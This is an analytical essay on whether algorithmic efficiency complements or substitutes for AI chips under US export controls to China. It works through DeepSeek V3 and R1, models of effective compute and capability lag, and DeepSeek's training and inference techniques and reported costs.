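# Algorithmic efficiency and compute under chip export controls: complement or substitute?

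## Chip controls, DeepSeek and the two arguments

Algorithmic efficiency in AI is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. It has risen quickly for more than a decade through better training methods, data and engineering. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, in the belief that a rival cannot easily do without computation. In December 2024 and January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong models despite these controls, and a dispute began over whether efficiency undoes the restrictions. Some argue that efficiency complements chips by making each one more useful, so the developers with the most chips stay ahead. Others argue that it substitutes for chips, so a laboratory with too few can make up the shortage with better methods.

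### Compute and scaling

Compute is the computing work available to an AI developer, counted in operations or in chips of a stated type. The basic unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), engineers at DeepSeek, report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training the company's V3 model took about 250 billion FLOPs per token, which is a word or part of one. Models of this size train on trillions of tokens.

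Training sets a model's internal numbers and ends in one long final run. Inference, or deployment, is running the finished model for users. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing about DeepSeek in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, put deployment at 60 to 80 percent of a typical AI company's compute. Some of that compute also supports development, because deployed models generate text that developers use to train later models. Experiment compute is what a laboratory uses for trials before the final run. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, compares these trials to chemistry, where researchers try many mixtures, discard most of them and publish the formula that worked.

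Developers buy so much compute because of scaling laws. A scaling law is an observed regularity that lets them predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Researchers measure a language model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. When they increase the size of the model, its training data and its compute together, the loss falls along a smooth curve, commonly of the form

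$L(C) = L_0 + aC^{-b}$

Here $C$ is training compute, $L_0$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to smaller runs. The exponent $b$ is small, so returns diminish. If $b$ is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of the removable loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 11 percent of what is left. Each further reduction of the same size takes a multiple of the compute needed for the one before. The curve does not predict particular skills, but lower loss has generally come with wider ability, and developers have spent accordingly. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Barath Harithas puts the training of GPT-4 at roughly 25,000 chips and cites expert estimates that a single leading model could take millions of chips by 2030.

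Since 2024, developers have also found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, do better when they use more compute during inference. RAND treats this as an additional scaling law, and it makes chips that are good at inference more important to the competition than before.

Algorithmic efficiency lowers the compute that a given result requires. RAND estimates that this requirement halved about every eight months over twelve years, which makes eighteen halvings, or a 262,000-fold reduction. Better hardware has cut training costs further. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. Analysts combine the two trends in a measure called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to the methods of a reference year. A laboratory that doubles its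 efficiency gains as much effective compute as one that keeps its old methods and doubles its chips.

### The controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, announced the original controls on 7 October 2022 in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They covered the most powerful AI chips, supercomputers, and the equipment Chinese factories would need to make their own advanced chips. The rules for chips took effect two weeks later.

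The 2022 rule covered only chips that crossed two thresholds, one for processing speed and one for interconnect bandwidth, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The H100, then the leading chip from the American designer Nvidia, crossed both. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for the Chinese market that kept the H100's speed at the low-precision arithmetic used in AI training but had slower links. The direct connection between neighbouring chips fell from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Zhao and colleagues. Nvidia also reduced the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models.

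Slow links between chips delay training because thousands of chips train a large model together. Each holds part of the model or works on part of the data, and they must exchange results at every step. They do no useful work while they wait for data. The loss can be small if engineers arrange the traffic well. Heim and Huang judged that the H800 performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. The Bureau similarly found that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted by CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

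On 17 October 2023, the Bureau dropped the interconnect threshold and added a limit on performance density, which is processing speed divided by the area of the chip's silicon (*Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). According to CSET, the revised test requires a full licence for a data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more on the official scale of processing speed, or that scores at least 1,600 and has a density of at least 5.92. The density limit is meant to stop buyers from combining many small modern chips to do the work of a banned one. Officials said the revision would cover the H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. It took effect on 16 November, by which time Nvidia had had about a year to sell the chip to China lawfully. The revision also covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but Chinese companies could still rent advanced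 chips in other firms' data centres abroad. According to Mint, new Commerce Department rules had made this far harder by the end of 2026.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. RAND puts its processing performance at 6.7 times lower than the H100's, which makes it much worse for training. But its memory was fast, and inference often depends more on how quickly a chip can fetch data than on how quickly it can calculate. The H20 stayed on sale through 2024, although in December the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the component that gives such chips their advantage.

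In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge (Nellis and Freifeld, *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*). By July the administration had said it would let sales resume. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales (Fortune, 2025).

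A larger concession followed on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In return, the government would receive a 25 percent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 belongs to the same generation as the H100, and Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that it is six times as powerful as the H20. On 13 January 2026 the Bureau replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review, in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Applicants must show, among other things, that the sale will not reduce production capacity for American customers and that an independent US laboratory has tested the product.

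China then blocked the chips itself. That same January, *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say* (The Standard) reported that customs authorities had barred the H200 and that officials had told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary. In late February an American enforcement official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Beijing loosened its position slightly over the summer, and the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, were reported in August (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland in volume, anonymous sources told Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*,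 2026). One of them said that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The report attributes the policy to Beijing's reluctance to depend on American technology. Chinese demand was still strong. In October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year before.

### DeepSeek V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3 in the last week of December 2024. Zhao and colleagues say the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, while the largest American and Chinese companies were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. RAND describes V3 as a GPT-4-level model. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million, which covers only the final run.

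R1, a reasoning model built on V3, followed on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration. DeepSeek offered it at about 4 percent of the price of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and published its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. Heim and Huang thought the company had timed the release for political effect, and pointed out that benchmark results for a preview of R1 had been public since November. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 percent, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company in American stock-market history. The sell-off made sense if cheaper models would mean fewer chips sold.

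Commentators drew opposite lessons for policy. Some, RAND reports, concluded that the controls had backfired and that Washington should lift them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which stood to gain from their removal, called them "a failure" because Chinese companies were turning to their own technology (Oelofse, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD to pay US 15% of AI chip sales to China*). RAND, along with Heim and Huang, disagreed, arguing that DeepSeek had trained V3 on a chip that the 2022 rule failed to block and that the stricter 2023 rule had not been in force long enough to have its effect. They could also cite a remark by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

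### The multiplier argument

Those who see efficiency as a complement to compute reason as follows.

1. Efficiency gains multiply compute. A method that halves the operations needed for a given result also doubles what a fixed stock of chips can do. Heim and Huang call the first consequence the access effect, since a given capability comes within reach of smaller developers. The second is the performance effect, since large developers can use the same method to build something more powerful. Suppose one laboratory has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000. If both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, they have the equivalent of 200,000 and 20,000 chips under the old method.

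2. Efficiency gains spread. Researchers publish, change employers and study one another's models, and DeepSeek itself described its methods in detail. Developers that publish little may already have found the same improvements in private, a possibility that RAND raises about the leading American companies. No laboratory keeps an efficiency lead for long.

3. The ratio of compute therefore decides who leads. If every laboratory works at roughly the same efficiency $E$, the ratio of their effective compute is $EC_1/EC_2$, and $E$ cancels out. The larger stock of chips pays for a larger final run, and also for more experiments, which is where the next efficiency gains come from, and for more users, whose activity helps to produce training data.

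4. Cheaper capability raises the demand for compute. When each operation yields more, people find more uses worth paying for, and total use can grow even as each task needs less (economists call this the Jevons paradox). Reasoning models add to the effect because they turn extra compute into better answers.

On this argument, a country with fewer chips stays behind however clever its engineers are, and each gain in efficiency makes a shortage of chips a greater disadvantage. V3 would therefore be a case for tighter controls. The argument requires only that controls preserve the ratio of US to Chinese compute, even if they do not keep any particular capability out of China.

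### The substitution argument

Those who see efficiency as a substitute for compute start with the level of capability a laboratory wants to reach and ask how many chips that requires.

1. A laboratory can reach a fixed capability with fewer and fewer chips. At the halving time of eight months that RAND gives, the compute required for a given result falls tenfold in about 27 months. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's chips could thus match today's best model in a little over two years without buying any more. Many uses depend on reaching a certain level and gain little from being first: Heim and Huang themselves grant that controls do less to hinder applications with a single user. Nor does a country need parity in chips. Harithas, who expects scale to win in the long run, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one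 laboratory to keep up.

2. Scarcity drives invention. A company that can buy another cluster has less reason to redesign its software, while a company that cannot must get more out of the chips it has. Zhao and colleagues write that they fitted each design decision in V3 to the limits of the hardware. Harithas takes the possibility further. Today's models need enormous compute, he argues, because their basic design, the transformer, grew up around the chips that were available, and China has every incentive to find algorithms that would make American controls matter less.

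3. What a laboratory learns under scarcity outlasts the scarcity. Its engineers keep their methods when more chips arrive, and can then apply them at a larger scale. The same pressure gives Chinese chipmakers customers whom Nvidia would otherwise have served, and the revenue with which to improve. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025, according to a broker's estimate that Mint cites.

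It takes more to show that chip controls backfire than to show that they fail. The claim that they fail requires only that China can obtain enough chips for the capabilities that matter. The claim that they backfire requires that scarcity led China to develop methods or industries that it would otherwise have developed later or not at all, and that these are worth more than the chips it went without.

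## What it means for efficiency to replace compute or to multiply it

The multiplier argument and the substitution argument start from the same formula. Write $C$ for a developer's compute, $A$ for its algorithmic efficiency and $E$ for its effective compute (in the ratio above, $E$ stood for efficiency alone). Then

$E = A \times C$

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation from the research institute Epoch AI, defines $A$ as the number of "effective" FLOPs that one actual FLOP is worth. If $A$ is 1 for the methods of the reference year, methods that reach the same result with a quarter of the operations have an $A$ of 4.

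Nobody can observe $A$ directly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) defined it by comparing the operations needed to train 2018 models with those that would have been needed to scale up 2012 models to the same capabilities. The paper measured a 25-fold gain but argued that the gain might be 100-fold or more for new capabilities. The size of $A$ therefore depends somewhat on which capability is used for the comparison.

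Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated $A$ from more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each of a model's parameters (its internal numbers) and each word of its training data count for more each year. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the two yearly gains multiply into one yearly gain in $A$. They estimated that $A$ doubled about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is about 2.7-fold growth a year, close to RAND's estimate. Their figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

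### A fixed target and a moving leader

Suppose a laboratory wants to reach a fixed level of effective compute, $E^*$. The compute it needs is

$C = E^*/A$

If $E^*$ took 100,000 chips with the reference methods, it takes 25,000 once $A$ reaches 4 and 10,000 once $A$ reaches 10. Efficiency substitutes for chips in the sense that any pair of $A$ and $C$ with the right product will do. Ho and colleagues recount an example from image recognition, where matching AlexNet, the leading system of 2012, took one forty-fourth of the original compute by 2019. Hampton (2025) calls substituting efficiency for chips the "work smart, not hard" approach to export controls in *Can China Build Advanced AI Without Advanced Chips?*

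The multiplier argument gives every laboratory the same efficiency. If a leader and a follower, marked $L$ and $F$, each have their own, the ratio of their effective compute is

$\frac{E_L}{E_F} = \frac{A_L}{A_F} \times \frac{C_L}{C_F}$

When the two are equally efficient, the first fraction is 1 and only the ratio of compute remains. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips must be ten times as efficient as the leader to match it. If both become ten times as efficient as they were, the gap between them stays the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) applies this test to laboratories with about a tenth of the leaders' compute, including several Chinese ones. A new method narrows their gap only if it helps them more than it helps the leaders.

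Inference compute can also replace some training compute. A model that reasons for longer, or makes many attempts and keeps the best, can match a model that had more training. Epoch's *GATE* assumes that ten to a hundred times the inference compute makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training compute. This substitution works only over a few orders of magnitude, and the developer pays for the extra inference on every use but for training only once. A laboratory that can buy inference chips like the H20 can therefore make up for part of a shortage of training chips.

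### What an extra chip is worth

Whether efficiency complements chips is a separate question, and the answer depends on what one values. Economists call two inputs Edgeworth complements if more of one raises the marginal product of the other, meaning the output that one more unit adds. Mathematically, the cross-derivative of output with respect to the two inputs must be positive. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) applies this test to workers and AI.

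Let $V(E)$ be the value of having effective compute $E$. An extra unit of compute adds $A\,V'(E)$. Differentiating that with respect to $A$ gives

$\frac{\partial^2 V}{\partial A\,\partial C} = V'(E) + E\,V''(E)$

The first term is positive because a higher $A$ makes an extra chip do more work. The second is negative wherever returns diminish, because that work adds to a larger total. If value rises as a power of $E$, such as $E^{0.5}$, the first term is larger and higher efficiency makes an extra chip worth more. If value is the logarithm of $E$, the two terms cancel, and an extra chip adds the same value whatever $A$ is. If value flattens faster than a logarithm, higher efficiency makes an extra chip worth less.

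Each of these cases has some support. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to "virtual employees" and argues that the number an economy can field is proportional to its compute. On that view, value is proportional to $E$, and doubling $A$ doubles what each extra chip contributes.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measured capability instead of quantity. It used the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation organisation METR: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes half the time. To hold $A$ fixed, the paper compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because the developers had trained each family with the same methods. The time horizon rose roughly as $E^{0.45}$, so a tenfold gap in effective compute corresponds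 to a 2.8-fold gap in task length. The fit was close, but it rested on only two families, and the trend flattened somewhat among the largest models.

The scaling-law loss curve leads to a third answer. If $E$ replaces $C$ in that curve and the exponent is 0.05, as in the earlier example, a higher $A$ slightly reduces how much an extra chip lowers the loss.

| What one values | How it rises with $E$ | Change in what an extra chip adds when $A$ doubles |
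|---|---|---|
| Number of AI workers | $E$ | +100% |
| Length of task a model can do | $E^{0.45}$ | +37% |
| Number of doublings of $E$ | $\log E$ | none |
| Reduction in loss | $-E^{-0.05}$ | −3% |

The second and third rows can describe the same experiment. In the results of Whitfill and colleagues, efficiency and chips are complements if task length is measured in minutes, but neither complements nor substitutes if it is measured in doublings. The claim that every efficiency gain makes a chip shortage a greater disadvantage is therefore safe for a developer who wants to run as many copies of a model as possible, but much weaker for one whose success depends on doublings. In every row but the first, an extra chip also adds more at a laboratory with few chips than at an equally efficient one with many, which is one reason a company as efficient as DeepSeek could still complain about the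 embargo.

### Elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, usually written $\sigma$, measures how readily a producer replaces one input with another. It is the percentage by which the producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If chips become 1 percent more expensive relative to researchers, a laboratory with an elasticity of 2 uses 2 percent fewer chips per researcher, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 uses 0.5 percent fewer. Inputs are gross substitutes if $\sigma$ is above 1 and gross complements if it is below 1, the definitions that *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) uses for AI and workers. When an input becomes more expensive, a producer spends a smaller share of its budget on it if the inputs are gross substitutes, but a larger share if they are gross complements, because the input is hard to replace.

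By this measure, $E = A \times C$ lies exactly on the border between complements and substitutes. Its elasticity is 1 because a laboratory with 1 percent less compute always needs about 1 percent more efficiency to keep $E$ the same, however many chips it starts with.

Two inputs can be both gross substitutes and Edgeworth complements. In the baseline economy of *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, workers and AI are gross substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2, yet more AI raises the marginal product of workers and so their wages. People who disagree about whether efficiency substitutes for chips or complements them may be applying different tests to the same facts.

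However, a laboratory cannot buy $A$ at a posted price. It produces $A$ from researchers' time and experiment compute, so a laboratory short of chips needs to know how far researchers' time can replace experiment compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between the two at 2.58 under one set of assumptions and about zero under another.

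Buyers can also substitute between AI services and other things, such as human labour, and this choice has its own elasticity. In an essay on DeepSeek from early 2025, Epoch AI argues that this elasticity determines whether algorithmic progress raises or lowers spending on AI compute. Suppose a buyer spends $10 of every $100 on AI, and an efficiency gain halves the price of AI. If the elasticity between AI and other goods is 2, the quantity of AI bought relative to other goods quadruples, and AI takes about $18 of every $100. If it is 0.5, that ratio rises by only 41 percent and AI takes about $7. If chips are the whole cost of AI and their price has not changed, chip purchases change in proportion to spending on AI, rising by about 80 percent in the first case and falling by about 27 percent in the second.

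A laboratory may replace chips with better methods in every model it trains, while at the same time its customers buy so much more AI that the industry needs more chips than before.

### How far behind, in months

A ratio of effective compute can be turned into a capability lag, the time since the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor $G$ each year. Then $t$ years ago it was $E_L/G^t$. Setting that equal to the follower's present $E_F$ and solving for $t$ gives

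$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln(E_L/E_F)}{\ln G}$

The denominator, $\ln G$, is the leader's yearly log growth. The lag depends on the logarithm of the gap, so each doubling of the gap adds the same number of months.

The figures below are illustrative. The baseline assumes a tenfold gap in compute, about what RAND reported for the United States and China in May 2025. It also assumes that the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and everyone's efficiency threefold, so the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Fivefold is on the high side, since *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, puts the growth of the largest training runs since 2018 at 4.2-fold a year. The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's essay.

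| Case | Gap in effective compute | Leader's growth per year | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10× | 15× | 10 months |
| Follower alone becomes 4× more efficient | 2.5× | 15× | 4 months |
| Growth slows | 10× | 4× | 20 months |
| Compute gap widens | 30× | 15× | 15 months |

In the second case, the follower gains six months from a fourfold efficiency advantage that the leader does not share. At this rate of growth, each doubling of the follower's relative efficiency or of its chips gains it about three months. Fourfold is a generous figure, though within the range that Epoch AI considers. Epoch AI guesses that training on the outputs of stronger models could shrink a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

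The third case could arise even if the balance of chips stayed the same. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects growth in compute to slow because larger data centres take longer to build. Meta's Hyperion cluster, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years. Whitfill and colleagues add that slower growth in compute would also slow efficiency gains, since new methods come from experiments that need compute. If compute grew fivefold every two years instead of every year, and efficiency threefold every two years, effective compute would grow about 3.9-fold a year. A follower that still had a tenth of the leader's chips would then be 20 months behind. A longer lag therefore doesn't prove that a follower has lost ground in compute.

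In the last case, tripling the compute gap adds only five months. Controls that removed two thirds of a rival's remaining chips would add no more than that, if nothing else changed.

A single efficiency improvement that both laboratories adopt multiplies their effective compute by the same factor and leaves the lag unchanged. A faster continuing rate of improvement shortens the lag, even when both benefit equally. The leader still has ten times the effective compute, but it passed the follower's present level more recently. If efficiency stood still and compute alone grew fivefold a year, the tenfold gap would mean a lag of 17 months instead of 10.

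Estimates of efficiency growth are uncertain enough to change all these numbers. Whitfill and colleagues estimate growth of 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Across that interval, the baseline lag falls from about 12 months to 5. Epoch AI has measured an average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14, so the formula gives lags of the right size. This is only weak evidence for the formula, because many combinations of gap and growth would give similar lags.

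The lag also depends on whose compute one counts. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. At the baseline growth rate, that fivefold gap would mean a lag of seven months. But no laboratory has a whole country's chips. The paper puts OpenAI's share of the world total at 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek's at barely 1 percent. It then assumes that China gathers 10 percent in one national project while the American leader has 15 to 20 percent. That gap of 1.5 to 2 times would mean a lag of two or three months, a little under the three to six months in the paper's own scenario. The $C$ in the formula should be the compute that a single project can use, which a country can raise by concentrating its chips as well as by acquiring more.

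The same arithmetic shows why the two arguments can both be right. If efficiency grows threefold a year, a follower that buys no more chips matches the leader's present model after about 25 months, which is largely consistent with the substitution argument. By then the leader, still growing 15-fold a year, has about 290 times the follower's effective compute, and the follower's lag has grown from 10 months to 25. The substitution argument is about how soon a laboratory can reach a fixed level, which is what matters to a firm that needs a good translation system. A firm that wants to sell the best model in the world has to stay close to a leader that keeps improving, and the multiplier argument is about how close it can stay.

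### What the model takes for granted

These results hold only if three assumptions do.

**Equal efficiency.** Both laboratories must have the same $A$. The estimate by Ho and colleagues cannot test this, because it treats efficiency as a function of the date and so assigns every laboratory the same $A$ in any given year. AI Futures Project thinks the assumption is nearly true, for much the same reasons given in the multiplier argument. But a laboratory short of compute could have a higher $A$ than its rivals if scarcity makes it more inventive, or a lower one if the largest laboratories keep their methods secret.

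**Efficiency independent of compute.** The formula assumes that a laboratory can combine any level of efficiency $A$ with any amount of compute $C$. This fails if research itself takes compute. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues make efficiency growth depend on both researchers and experiments, with weights estimated for OpenAI. Those weights imply that a laboratory with as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of its experiment compute would settle at about half the leader's efficiency, if it learned nothing from anyone else. With a tenth of the researchers as well, it would settle at about a ninth. Halved efficiency would turn a tenfold gap in chips into a twentyfold gap in effective compute, and lengthen the baseline lag from 10 months to 13.

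The assumption also fails if a method saves a larger share of compute at large scale than at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that much of the measured efficiency progress may come from growing compute budgets. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their model in which better methods change the exponents of the scaling law, so that the gain varies with scale. These versions fitted the data almost as well as the simple multiplier. Epoch's modellers concede in *GATE* that their single efficiency number omits such differences.

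**No ceiling on capability.** A leader keeps its lead only if more effective compute continues to improve capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives handwritten digit recognition as a case where it stopped doing so. Classifiers passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has added almost nothing since. Once a leader reaches such a ceiling, further growth in its compute no longer extends its lead. If a follower then has a tenth of the effective compute needed to reach the ceiling and increases it 15-fold a year, it catches up in capability in about 10 months, even though the leader still has ten times the chips.

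## What DeepSeek's efficiency gains were and how much they saved

The formula $E = A \times C$ treats efficiency as a single number. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's own description of its model, gives an idea of what went into that number at DeepSeek. The chip time of a training run equals the operations it needs divided by the operations each chip completes in an hour. DeepSeek reduced chip time both by needing fewer operations and by getting more out of each chip. It also reduced the compute needed to run the finished model, a large, separate saving because most of an AI company's compute goes to deployment.

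### Mixture of experts

V3 is a transformer that passes every token through 61 layers. In each layer, attention gathers information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network, which holds most of the parameters, processes each token separately. In an ordinary "dense" model, every token uses every parameter. In all but its first three layers, V3 replaces the single large feed-forward network with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes all tokens. A routing function scores the other 256 for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token.

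Mixture of experts saves operations because it uses only some of the model's parameters for each token, and training takes six or seven operations per token for each parameter in use. A dense model of V3's size would need about 18 times as many operations, but it would also be more capable, so the saving at equal ability is less than 18-fold. The technique does not save memory, since the chips must still hold all 671 billion parameters.

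The experts sit on different chips, so if the router favours a few of them, the other chips wait. Earlier developers discouraged this with a penalty during training, which made the model somewhat worse. DeepSeek instead added a small adjustment to each expert's routing score, which is lowered after a training step in which the expert received too many tokens and raised after one in which it received too few. In a comparison on a 229-billion-parameter model, this method raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 40.2 to 46.3, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

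None of this depends on restricted chips, and large operators may gain the most. The smallest unit DeepSeek uses to generate text with V3 has 320 chips, nearly all of which hold one expert each. The company concedes that a unit this size may burden small teams.

### Multi-head latent attention

When a model writes a new token, attention compares it with all the earlier ones. Each earlier token has a key, which the model uses to calculate the token's relevance, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes. The model stores both in the KV cache. The cache grows with the text, and the chip must read it again for every new token, which is why the H20's fast memory made it useful for inference.

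Multi-head latent attention shrinks V3's cache of keys and values to less than 2 percent of its usual size. Each layer has 128 attention heads, and each head would normally store a key and a value of 128 numbers apiece for every token, or 32,768 numbers per token per layer. The method stores 512 numbers from which the model rebuilds the keys and values, and another 64 that carry the token's position, for a total of 576. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the cache shrinks from more than 500 gigabytes to about 9. An H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025).

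Few developers would start from the larger figure, though, because many already let the parallel comparisons share keys and values. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's paper on its later models, uses a version with eight shared sets as a common baseline. V3's cache is about 72 percent smaller than that version's. The CloudMatrix384 paper gives a saving of up to 93.3 percent.

Rebuilding the keys and values takes a little extra calculation, but DeepSeek reports that quality stays comparable to that of standard attention. The method helps little in training because the cache exists only when the model generates text. It greatly helps any company that serves long documents or long chains of reasoning, whichever chips the company owns. Nvidia also had not cut the H800's memory to comply with the 2022 rule.

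### Training in eight bits

Developers commonly train language models with numbers stored in 16 bits, but DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication in an 8-bit format called FP8. In theory, a chip multiplies 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers also take half the memory, and half the bandwidth when chips exchange them.

Eight bits can represent only a narrow range of sizes. Engineers scale a block of numbers so that the largest fits, but a single outlier can then push the others towards zero. DeepSeek scaled the model's intermediate results in groups of 128, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of precision when it adds up the products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of nearly 2 percent in one test. Its software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every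 128 additions. DeepSeek kept attention and a few other sensitive parts in higher precision.

To check the result, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. Their loss stayed within 0.25 percent of the loss from 16-bit training. Under the earlier example scaling law, with an exponent of 0.05, a loss 0.25 percent higher would be equivalent to wasting perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the compute, depending on how much of the loss more compute could remove. That is small compared with the gain from nearly doubling the speed, although DeepSeek does not report the speed-up over the whole run.

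Laboratories with newer chips can gain more from this than DeepSeek did. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the controls keep out of China, supports scaling in small groups in hardware, whereas DeepSeek had to implement it in software.

### Multi-token prediction

DeepSeek added an extra layer to V3 that predicts the token after the next one. Training corrects the model for errors in both predictions, so it learns more from each passage of text. In DeepSeek's test on a 229-billion-parameter model, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7, but the loss on ordinary text barely changed, from 0.658 to 0.657, and the MMLU score fell by about a point. The training gain is therefore hard to express as an amount of compute saved.

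The gain in text generation is easier to measure. While the main model produces one token, the extra layer drafts the next, and the main model checks the draft on its following pass. DeepSeek found that between 85 and 90 percent of the drafts were right, so most passes yield two tokens, and V3 generates text about 1.8 times as fast. This saves time and memory traffic, since one pass through the cache serves two tokens, but it doesn't save operations, because the main model still processes every token it keeps as well as the drafts it rejects. A laboratory with the best available chips gains in the same way.

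### Scheduling around slow links

DeepSeek trained V3 on 256 machines with eight H800s each. It puts the bandwidth between chips in the same machine at 160 gigabytes per second (the 400 given earlier is the rated total for both directions) and the bandwidth between machines at 50. Each layer's experts are spread across 64 chips in eight machines, so tokens constantly have to move between chips. DeepSeek estimated that this traffic would take about as long as the calculation, so doing one after the other instead of both at once would have made each step take roughly twice as long.

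DeepSeek's solution was to limit each token to experts on at most four machines and to send it across the slow network only once per machine. The receiving chip then forwards the token over the faster internal links to the chips that hold the chosen experts. Because these links are 3.2 times as fast, each machine can forward a token to about three experts without delay.

The other part is a schedule called DualPipe, which divides the model into 16 stages on different chips and feeds in batches of data from both ends. Each chip therefore has two batches and can calculate for one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek reports that nearly all the communication takes place during calculation.

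DeepSeek's method compensates for the missing bandwidth by reserving 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip, about 15 percent, solely for managing traffic. The schedule also needs two copies of the model's parameters.

Owners of H100s, whose internal links are more than twice as fast, need the forwarding trick less. They still benefit from hiding traffic on the slow network between machines, where communication between experts is the biggest problem. DeepSeek calculated for its V4-Pro model that each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second. Bandwidth beyond that ratio adds almost nothing, and the company advises chipmakers to use the silicon for something else.

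### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek's famous cost figure is a short sum. It multiplies the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

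The reported chip-hours are consistent with the rest of DeepSeek's account. A cluster of 2,048 chips provides 49,152 chip-hours a day, so the total would take about 57 days. The dollar figure depends on the assumed price, and at $3 per chip-hour it would be $8.4 million.

DeepSeek says the sum excludes the cost of earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers train a model with and without a component to see what it contributes. The excluded costs would include failed runs from the research period. DeepSeek says the final run had no failures and never had to return to an earlier saved version. Heim and Huang say the sum also omits staff time, data and infrastructure. The rental price covers using the cluster for 57 days, but not buying one.

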